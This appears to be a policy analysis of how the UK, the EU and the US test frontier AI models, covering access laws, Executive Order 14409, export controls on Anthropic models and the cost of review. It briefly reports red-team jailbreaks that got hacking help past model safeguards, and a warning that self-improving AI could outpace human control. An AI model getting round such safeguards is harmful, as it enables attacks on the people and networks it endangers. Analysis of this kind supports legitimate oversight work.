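Developers may also be more open with testers who cannot punish them. An engineer who suspects a safeguard is weak has more reason to tell a specialist who might help fix it than to tell an official who might ban the product.

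The Tony Blair Institute also wanted AISI to stay out of regulation. It preferred giving existing regulators more money and expertise to creating a new regulator for all of AI, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. The business committee adopted half of this advice. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's report, and their employers would presumably rather deal with a scientific institute than with an enforcer. That is a reason not to treat the argument as disinterested, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

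Separation also has drawbacks. The new regulator would need enough technical staff to understand AISI's findings and to defend its decisions in court, and it would compete with AISI for the same small group of experts.

Deciding what AISI should share with the regulator is harder. If AISI must pass on everything it learns, developers will be as guarded with it as with the regulator, but if it may keep some findings private, the regulator could miss the evidence it most needs. A possible compromise is for AISI to report only serious dangers that a developer has failed to fix within a set time. Developers could then discuss ordinary flaws freely, though they would still have a reason to play down the worst ones.

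### How the European Union does it

In the European Union, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, does both jobs. As a first step under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information.

If this doesn't settle whether the developer is obeying the law, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate serious risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests. The Commission may request access through the interface that ordinary software developers use, or by deeper technical means, including source code. The request must include reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing. Before the request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the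 developer's own tests and safeguards.

If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can use Article 93 to demand that the developer reduce the risk. It can also demand that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

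The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026. No compulsory evaluation of a frontier model seems to have become public in the four months after that, so Europe cannot yet offer Britain much evidence about how compulsory testing works in practice. The power may still be having an effect, because a developer that knows the Commission can demand access may provide it during the dialogue, and outsiders would then see no formal case.

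The European power is also limited, because the Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. AISI's voluntary agreements give it access to models before release, when problems are easiest to fix. A British law copied from Article 92 would therefore strengthen AISI's position on models already on the market but would not replace its early access. It would probably not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic had offered that model only to American organisations.

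### Power to test and power to block

A right to test a model is different from a right to stop its release, though people often argue about them together. The table compares AISI's position with the EU's powers and the Commons committee's proposal.

| Power | AISI now | EU AI Office and Commission | Proposed British regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Only if the developer agrees | Mostly only if the developer agrees | Independent evaluators would get access to designated high-risk systems |
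| Test a model already on sale | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, by formal request | Independent evaluators would get access to designated high-risk systems |
| Learn about serious incidents | Only if the developer reports them | Developers of the most powerful models must report them | Developers would have to report them |
| Delay or forbid a release | No | No general system of advance approval | Yes |
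| Restrict or withdraw a model after release | No | Yes | Yes, by suspending the service |

A law could give AISI the right to test any model sold in Britain without the right to block its sale. AISI could still warn hospitals and banks about a new kind of attack, tell the developer what to fix, and publish its findings if the developer did nothing. This would be compulsory testing, which counts as heavy regulation only if it applies to many developers. It would solve the problem of access, but a company could still ignore a warning and release the model.

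Giving a regulator the power to block models but not to test them would be worse. It would have to rely on the company's own evidence, so it might block a safe model out of caution or allow a dangerous one without knowing the risk.

The committee asked for both, so its plan would be heavy regulation if Parliament adopted it in full. But Parliament could pass the access provisions without the power to block. Someone can therefore support compulsory testing and still oppose licensing, which needs its own justification.

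### Could a British law bind foreign companies?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a power of access, although it acknowledged that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and are beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. This does not necessarily defeat the proposal, because Parliament can still set conditions for selling a product in Britain, wherever the seller has its headquarters. How well this would work depends on where and how the company offers the model.

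The easiest case is a model on sale in Britain, because the company has British customers and revenue that it does not want to lose, and it may have British offices. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, argued for using this leverage to open up companies' methods and data. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes him as saying that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and reports his view that it should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Narayan has claimed some success in standing up to "the richest man in the world", apparently in a dispute over AI-generated intimate images. If that claim is right, British pressure can work on a foreign company whose product is already available in the country.

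A law could, for example, require companies to give AISI access to a model a month before its British launch. A company could respond by launching the model elsewhere first. AISI would still get its month of testing, and British customers would wait for the model, but criminals abroad could use it against British networks during that month.

Britain cannot threaten to block the sale of a model that a company already does not offer there, as was the case with Mythos 5.1. Parliament could try to make access to that model a condition of selling the company's others, but that would be a much more aggressive law, and the company might reasonably ask why Britain should test a product that is not sold there.

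Once a developer has published an open-weight model's parameters, AISI can download and test the model without anyone's permission. A legal right of access would help only before publication, and it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that does no business in Britain.

American law could also forbid a company from giving the access to its models that British law requires. The export control order that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could use them, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest quickly enough, so it turned the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

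Under an order like that, a company facing a British demand for access would break American law if it gave AISI the model without a licence, and British law if it refused. An American company would almost certainly obey its own government, which can do far more damage to its business.

The American government's legal position is not completely secure. The claim that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it is novel, according to Mondaq. Existing rules cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but a frontier model stays on American servers and foreigners send it requests. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, called the authority "unsettled". A court might eventually reject it, but AISI needs a model in the weeks before release and cannot wait for a lawsuit.

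The September restriction was different because the White House reportedly made a request, not an order. A company can decline a request more easily if it can point to a legal duty elsewhere. A British access law might therefore have helped with a model on sale in Britain, though the White House could then have issued an order.

So a British law could bind foreign companies to some extent. It would work best against a developer that sells in Britain and is merely reluctant to cooperate, and least well if the US government were determined to resist it.

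Some proposals therefore don't rely on law. In *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, published in July 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain could lose access to AI "at the whim of its partners" and called for a realistic plan to build its own capabilities. The business committee wants model access to be part of international negotiations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI make itself useful in ways that depend less on early access, such as supporting British testing firms and researching how to verify what AI systems have done. An agreement with Washington would address the September problem most directly, but Narayan admitted it might not last.

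### Would compulsion cost cooperation?

People who prefer the voluntary system argue that a law would give AISI less than it gets now. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes the "deep system access" that developers have given AISI and its American counterpart. A statute can require a company to deliver a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to require an engineer to mention an odd result nobody asked about, or to suggest where testers should look next. If a finding could lead to a fine or a ban, the company's lawyers would want to check each answer first, and the company might provide only what the law required.

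This objection is serious because testers depend heavily on informal help. They have limited time with each model, and its developer knows it far better than they do. Narayan has said that early access gives Britain a window into frontier AI development, as Paul Sandle reported in August 2026. A government that replaced that access with a narrow legal entitlement could end up knowing less.

But leading developers are asking for compulsory rules. OpenAI now wants governments to impose mandatory safety requirements on frontier companies, including independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators in the principles for legislation he published in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.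 TechRadar noted that rich companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than smaller rivals, so these companies may gain from them. Even so, they would find it awkward to stop cooperating over rules that were roughly what they had asked for.

The benefits that persuade companies to work with AISI, such as free expert help, would also remain under a law. The objection that a law would spoil informal cooperation doesn't apply to developers that refuse to share their models, because they aren't cooperating in the first place.

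Developers would probably be less candid with AISI if Parliament turned it into a regulator. The loss of candour would probably be smaller if AISI kept its voluntary agreements and could demand access only when a developer refused. Nobody has good evidence about the size of the effect in either case, though the EU may provide some if developers are more guarded with the AI Office than with AISI.

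### The government's position after AISI's letter

British ministers have repeatedly declined to rule out legislation, but they have not committed to an access law. In July 2025, some months after the government promised to consult on giving AISI a statutory basis, an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan told Sandle in August 2026 that the government would consider regulation if that came to seem the right mechanism.

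The day after the Telegraph reported that AISI had regained access, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" without relying on law alone. He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but nobody could enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The comparison supports his point that laws need expert institutions to enforce them, but it also supports his critics, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI has none.

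AISI then gave ministers a much stronger and unusually direct warning in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November, which the government published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). AISI said that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Signs of self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. AISI said it was highly uncertain about where the current course would lead.

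Burnham responded with four principles in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*: people should be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong; developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain leads it in 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

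The principles on reporting and independent checks resemble what the Commons committee wants. But Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations, and his office announced no bill to make them accept it. It did mention the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations that run essential services, data centres or managed IT services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That might help Britain respond to an attack carried out with AI, but it would not give AISI a right to test the model used.

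Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. The business committee had already warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so a formal response to the committee's proposals would be due around mid-January 2027.

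## Whether testing turns into approval: the United States in 2026

While British MPs asked whether AISI needed legal powers, critics in the United States worried that a testing programme without such powers would grow into a licensing system. Events in 2026 partly tested that worry. Between 5 May and 12 June, the Trump administration signed testing agreements with three more developers and drafted a review process for frontier models, which it dropped and then revived. It then used a different law to restrict two models Anthropic had just released.

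### The argument step by step

Once a government can measure a dangerous ability, officials have to decide how much is too much, so they set a threshold. Developers whose models cross it come to expect a review and plan their releases around it. Skipping the review starts to look reckless, and releasing a model after a bad result becomes difficult. Officials then control releases in practice, and Congress may write the arrangement into law.

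Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes how this pressure could build without legislation. A voluntary scheme that most of an industry joins tends to become a "standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company. A developer sued over a harmful model might then lose partly because its competitors had let officials test their models and it had not.

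None of this has to happen, and different evidence bears on each step.

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A government that tests models sets thresholds | Officials use test results to sort models into those that need review and those that don't | Officials test for years without drawing a line |
| Developers come to expect review | Companies plan releases around it, and those that refuse suffer for it | A leading developer skips review and loses nothing |
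| Release depends on the result | Officials delay or change a release because of what a test found | Companies release models over the testers' objections |
| Approval becomes law | Congress requires approval and cites what testers found | Congress funds testing but leaves release to developers |

If a government adds controls after it starts testing, the tests may not have caused the controls. A frightening new model may have led the government to do both.

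### The order that Trump withdrew and then signed

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview from the public seems to have started the process. The decision alarmed officials in an administration that had tried to minimise AI regulation, as NPR reported in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change of approach. The administration's interest in vetting models therefore came at least partly from what a developer said about its own product, and might well have arisen even if CAISI had never tested anything.

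An early draft of an executive order would have made review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The version Trump was due to sign on 21 May made review voluntary but let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

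The signing may have been postponed for other reasons. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Some sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend.

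Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private. The main change from the draft gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR who used to advise Vice President JD Vance, called the order "practically the same document" and noted that fears of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained. Trump had objected to the draft as a threat to American leadership but then accepted most of it. Either he had minded the length of the delay more than the review itself, or security worries had outweighed his objection.

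The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model is covered and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and officials together choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

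Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners. NPR described it as a period before public release, but the public may have to wait longer. Neil Chilson, an analyst whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, pointed out that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving their views on partners. The review could therefore delay a cautious developer for more than 30 days, despite its 30-day limit.

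Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is evidence against the claim that the administration intended to create a licensing system. An agency that tried to build one on the order alone would contradict the order's text.

But the clause gives developers limited protection. It covers only the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Within ten days, the Commerce Department had used one of those laws against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and a president can replace it at any time.

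Dean Ball, who had supported the American institute partly because it lacked regulatory powers, thought the order was a mistake. He wrote that it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and asked what intelligence officials could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Mowshowitz went further, arguing that the order was effectively a licensing requirement because no sensible developer would refuse to take part. He cited Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, who made the narrower point that a company would need to participate if it wanted federal business.

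The order told the NSA to set a threshold, so that part of the argument holds. It is much less clear that a testing institute was responsible. CAISI does not appear in the text, and its parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role. The White House gave the central decision to an intelligence agency that already had its own technical staff and classified information. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, although CAISI had been testing for biological and chemical dangers too.

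### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August, White House staff went over it with companies. They did not plan to publish it, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details.

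Some of the framework's contents leaked the same day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. During the 30 days, reviewers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

The framework excluded open models and did not restrict them after release. This limits how far it could become a general licensing system, but it also leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw once they are public.

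A licensing system needs a rule that companies can satisfy, and this framework seems to have lacked one. But vague criteria also give officials more discretion, because a company can't prove that its model falls outside them. Ball had guessed in June that officials were classifying the benchmark to hide their failure to agree on anything better than the amount of computing used in training. The leaked description is compatible with his guess.

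Companies that officials had not briefed had to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they could not read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported a related complaint that secrecy might let Washington quietly decide "who gets a head start in the AI race". Even a voluntary review could give large developers such an advantage if they know what the testers look for and smaller ones don't. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

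The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) was still recommending that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. No public version of the framework appears to have come out by early December.

The secrecy makes it hard to check whether releases now depend on test results. If a developer delayed a model after a bad review, outsiders would probably see only the delay. Still, the leading companies seem to expect review. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, a request that makes sense only if those officials were going to review them. Anthropic had also promised in June to give the government more early access, though it did so after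 an experience that would have given any company a strong reason to cooperate.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Reddie.

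On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic's chief executive the export control order, which required a licence for foreign users and carried a threat of criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

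*Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) confirms that the department acted under the Export Administration Regulations. It administers these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The letter also covered "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

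Anthropic turned both models off for everyone the same day. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reported method gave access only to routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. The company had deliberately blocked some harmless requests to leave a margin for error, and it said the flaw fell within that margin. It still trained a new filter, which it said stopped the method more than 99 per cent of the time. The new filter would also wrongly block more ordinary programming requests.

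Anthropic had a strong interest in calling the flaw minor, and it cited only its own tests. But the government never published a competing assessment, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account. If Anthropic was right, the order treated a common weakness as an emergency. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Officials also had no agreed scale for deciding when a flaw was bad enough to act on. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would score a flaw by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could find it. A common scale might prevent another overreaction or give officials a more defensible reason to intervene.

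### Testing or export law?

CAISI's researchers did not find the flaw, but they later tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported this verdict publicly, and it had good reason to quote a favourable one. If its account is accurate, CAISI's findings helped the company's case and may have helped to end the suspension.

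Lutnick, however, wrote that the government had spent those two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Critics of testing fear this kind of approval. Anthropic could not offer its newest models freely for 18 days, until officials were satisfied with its safeguards. For those models, this was much the same as licensing.

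Even so, the suspension is poor evidence that testing leads to licensing. The government acted on a tip from a private company and used a law Congress passed in 2018, five years before the American institute existed. It could have sent the same letter even if CAISI had never opened. Having no government testing body might have been worse for Anthropic, because fewer people could have told officials that the repair had worked.

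A subtler version of the argument avoids this objection. Anthropic says it had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the June order. Those conversations may have accustomed the officials to thinking about releases one model at a time, which left them more prepared to intervene when Amazon's report arrived. This is plausible but nearly impossible to check, since fear of Mythos alone could have had the same effect.

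The controls also affected testing. When they ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help the testers. It then called for "strong regulation", applied equally to all frontier developers, and for a transparent process for government involvement in releases. A company that has just lost two products because of an unexplained letter may well prefer a law with published criteria. So secrecy and improvisation might lead to heavier regulation sooner than testing would, because they make companies less willing to defend the voluntary system.

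OpenAI's experience that month fits the critics' argument better. The White House asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. No export order forced OpenAI to agree. The company said it did not believe this process should become "the long-term default", which suggests it was going along with the request for now. Officials influenced the release without using any legal power. The case would be stronger evidence if the request had followed a bad test result, but Gold's report does not mention one.

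### Political use

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that involving the government in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware reported that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

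Londoño warns that officials could favour one company by approving its partners quickly while delaying another company's request. They would not have to break a rule to do this, since the order set no deadline for their input. This warning is more specific than the claim that testing leads to licensing, and it applies even if testing stays voluntary.

Nobody has shown that Lutnick ordered the June suspension out of hostility after the earlier quarrel with Anthropic, and he lifted the controls within three weeks. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that officials were worried about the technology and not just about Anthropic. But when the criteria are unpublished, even an honest official cannot prove that he treated two companies alike.

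In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, because under the order the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It also proposed that NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners. These changes would make favouritism harder without forcing any developer to take part. The assessors would add time and cost, though the centres already have secure facilities and staff.

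### What Congress has proposed

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the "up to $10 million" that Congress provided for fiscal 2026 but less than a quarter of AISI's annual budget before its recent increase.

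Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, or $600 million over the six years, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Even the $20 million is not guaranteed, since an authorisation only permits spending and Congress must provide the money separately.

This bill is evidence that testing does not inevitably lead to licensing. Members of both parties voted to make the testing body permanent, and Roll Call's account mentions no power over releases. But Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would establish CAISI in law, set rules on frontier safety and limit state AI laws. Legislators could more easily add duties to a permanent institute than to one that a commerce secretary can reorganise at will.

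Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, took a stricter approach in their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial modifications, and to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. Reviewers would check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range of dangers than Trump's order covers.

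The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway, which puts the bill just short of licensing. People who oppose government approval would probably oppose the bill too.

Default permission protects companies from a slow agency, but reviewers are most likely to run out of time on complicated new models, which are also the ones most worth reviewing. An agency short of staff might let such a model through because the deadline passed, or issue a long list of cautious recommendations on the last day to avoid losing its chance to comment.

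On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI had suggested something between the two bills. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. As under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, a developer could release its model if the government did not finish on time.

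| | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's proposal | Gottheimer–Lawler bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the review | NSA, with other agencies | CAISI | NSA |
| Must the developer take part? | No | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for covered models |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A limit that Congress would set | 30 days, plus up to 30 more |
| Can reviewers hold up a release? | Not under the order | Only until the review ends or time runs out | Generally yes, until the developer acts on their recommendations |
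| If the government is late | Developer remains free to release | Developer may release | Developer may release |

OpenAI's proposal would make testing compulsory but leave the final decision with the developer. Developers would still face strong pressure to follow CAISI's advice, since a company that ignored a published warning would have to explain itself to customers and perhaps to a court. OpenAI also wanted to ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised evaluation, so a developer that avoided testing would lose an important customer.

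The company has its own interests here. It can afford a review more easily than smaller rivals can, and it asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks. But it also offered to let the government publish bad news about its products, which a company would hardly propose if it only wanted to look responsible.

Gottheimer wants to go further, arguing that voluntary testing cannot replace a national security review and that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. His argument rests on the weakness of voluntary testing, not on anything CAISI discovered. If Congress eventually requires approval, critics will be able to say that testing came first, but the bill's sponsors would probably have wanted the requirement anyway.

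Both House bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Gottheimer was already talking in November about what the next Congress might do.

### CAISI's independence

CAISI mostly lost power in 2026, although it should have gained some if testing tends to give testers power. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and by November the centre still had no permanent director.

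The centre had also suddenly stopped publishing its research reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so this account should be treated with some caution.

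Critics told the agency that political appointees might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer relationship with the White House could bring CAISSI more prominence and money, which it needs. OpenAI had made a similar case in June, when it proposed that the centre's director answer to the commerce secretary or another cabinet member. But that line of responsibility would be formal, so Congress could question it, while an informal one makes it hard to tell who asked for a finding to change, or whether anyone did.

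The centre's decline weakens the idea that testers accumulate power over releases. In 2026 that power went to the NSA, the Commerce Department's export officials and the White House. This may be worse for developers than a strong institute, because a company has little basis for contesting a decision if the government publishes no test results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argued that officials should explain such decisions in public, and that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy.

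Meanwhile, the administration was asking companies to check themselves. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, who wanted "tremendous self-policing". Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal controls and "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. None of the milestones that CNA listed involves a government test.

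## What testing costs developers

In June 2026, White House advisers, including David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation, whichever agency ran the tests, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Whether they are right depends partly on how much testing costs developers. Testing may delay the release of a finished model, it takes staff time and computing power, and it might expose secrets. For a leading developer, the delay is probably by far the most expensive of these.

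### A formula for the cost

A rough estimate of the total cost, C, is:

C = s × D × R/365 + F + L

D is the length of the review in days. R is the extra revenue the new model would bring in each year, so R/365 is the daily amount. F is what the company spends on taking part, and L is the expected loss from leaks, which is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do.

The remaining term, s, is the share of the review during which the model is otherwise ready to sell. If the model is finished when the review begins and only the review is holding up its release, s is 1. If the company would have spent the whole period on its own safety tests anyway, s is 0 and the review causes no delay.

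Suppose a review lasts 30 days and the model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year. If the finished model waits for all 30 days (s = 1), the delay costs about $411 million. If it waits for only six of them (s = 0.2), the cost falls to about $82 million. These inputs are invented, and no developer has published its own.

R is easy to overestimate, because most of a large developer's customers already pay for its older models and will keep paying during the review. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion, so a new model that added $5 billion would raise revenue at a company of that size by about 8 per cent. The formula also counts revenue rather than profit. A model that isn't on sale doesn't use computing power to answer customers, and if the developer can use that power for something else, the delay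 costs it less than the formula suggests.

A developer can lower s by starting the review early, while it is still running its own tests or preparing its servers. This is much easier if it knows how long the review will take. Companies plan launches months ahead around product releases and customers' schedules, as TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* points out. A fixed, publicly known 30-day review could cost less than a ten-day review that might begin or end at any time. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was secret. That secrecy probably raises the cost for any company that officials haven't briefed.

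Testing a model early is cheapest, but it is less informative than testing later because the developer may still change the model after the testers have examined it.

### Revenue postponed and revenue lost

The formula counts each day's extra revenue as lost, but some of it may only be delayed. A bank that wants an AI model to rewrite its old software might wait a month and then buy the same amount of work. If all $411 million in the example arrived 30 days late, and the developer could have earned 10 per cent a year on the money, the delay would cost only about $3.4 million.

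By contrast, a customer who subscribes a month late does not normally pay for the missed month. The developer recovers that revenue only if the model's successor is also a month late, which keeps the model on sale for a month longer. If the successor comes out on its original date, the delay shortens the time the model is on sale, and the developer loses the revenue.

The loss can also exceed the formula's estimate. A customer tired of waiting might sign a one-year contract with a rival, so a 30-day delay could lose the developer 12 months of that customer's business.

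So a lot depends on whether customers have a good alternative. Cloutier and colleagues argue that they increasingly do, because the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. SemiAnalysis, which published their article, sells research to investors and the chip industry. Their argument also doesn't show how many customers would switch. But having these alternatives makes permanent losses more likely than in 2024, when a customer who wanted the best coding model had few options.

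### How long tests take

There is little public information about the length of government tests, and the available figures measure different things.

| Case | What the figure covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, spring 2026 | AISI's red team getting hacking advice past the safeguards | About 6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | From Anthropic's announcement to AISI's published results | 6 days |
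| GPT-5.6, June to July 2026 | From limited release to public release, with CAISI tests in between | 13 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | The longest the government may have a model before its release to trusted partners | 30 days |

The first two figures come from The Indian Express, and neither covers a full evaluation. The six hours cover only one successful attack, and the team would have needed more time to look for others and to check the company's fixes. AISI may have had Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, in which case its work took longer than six days.

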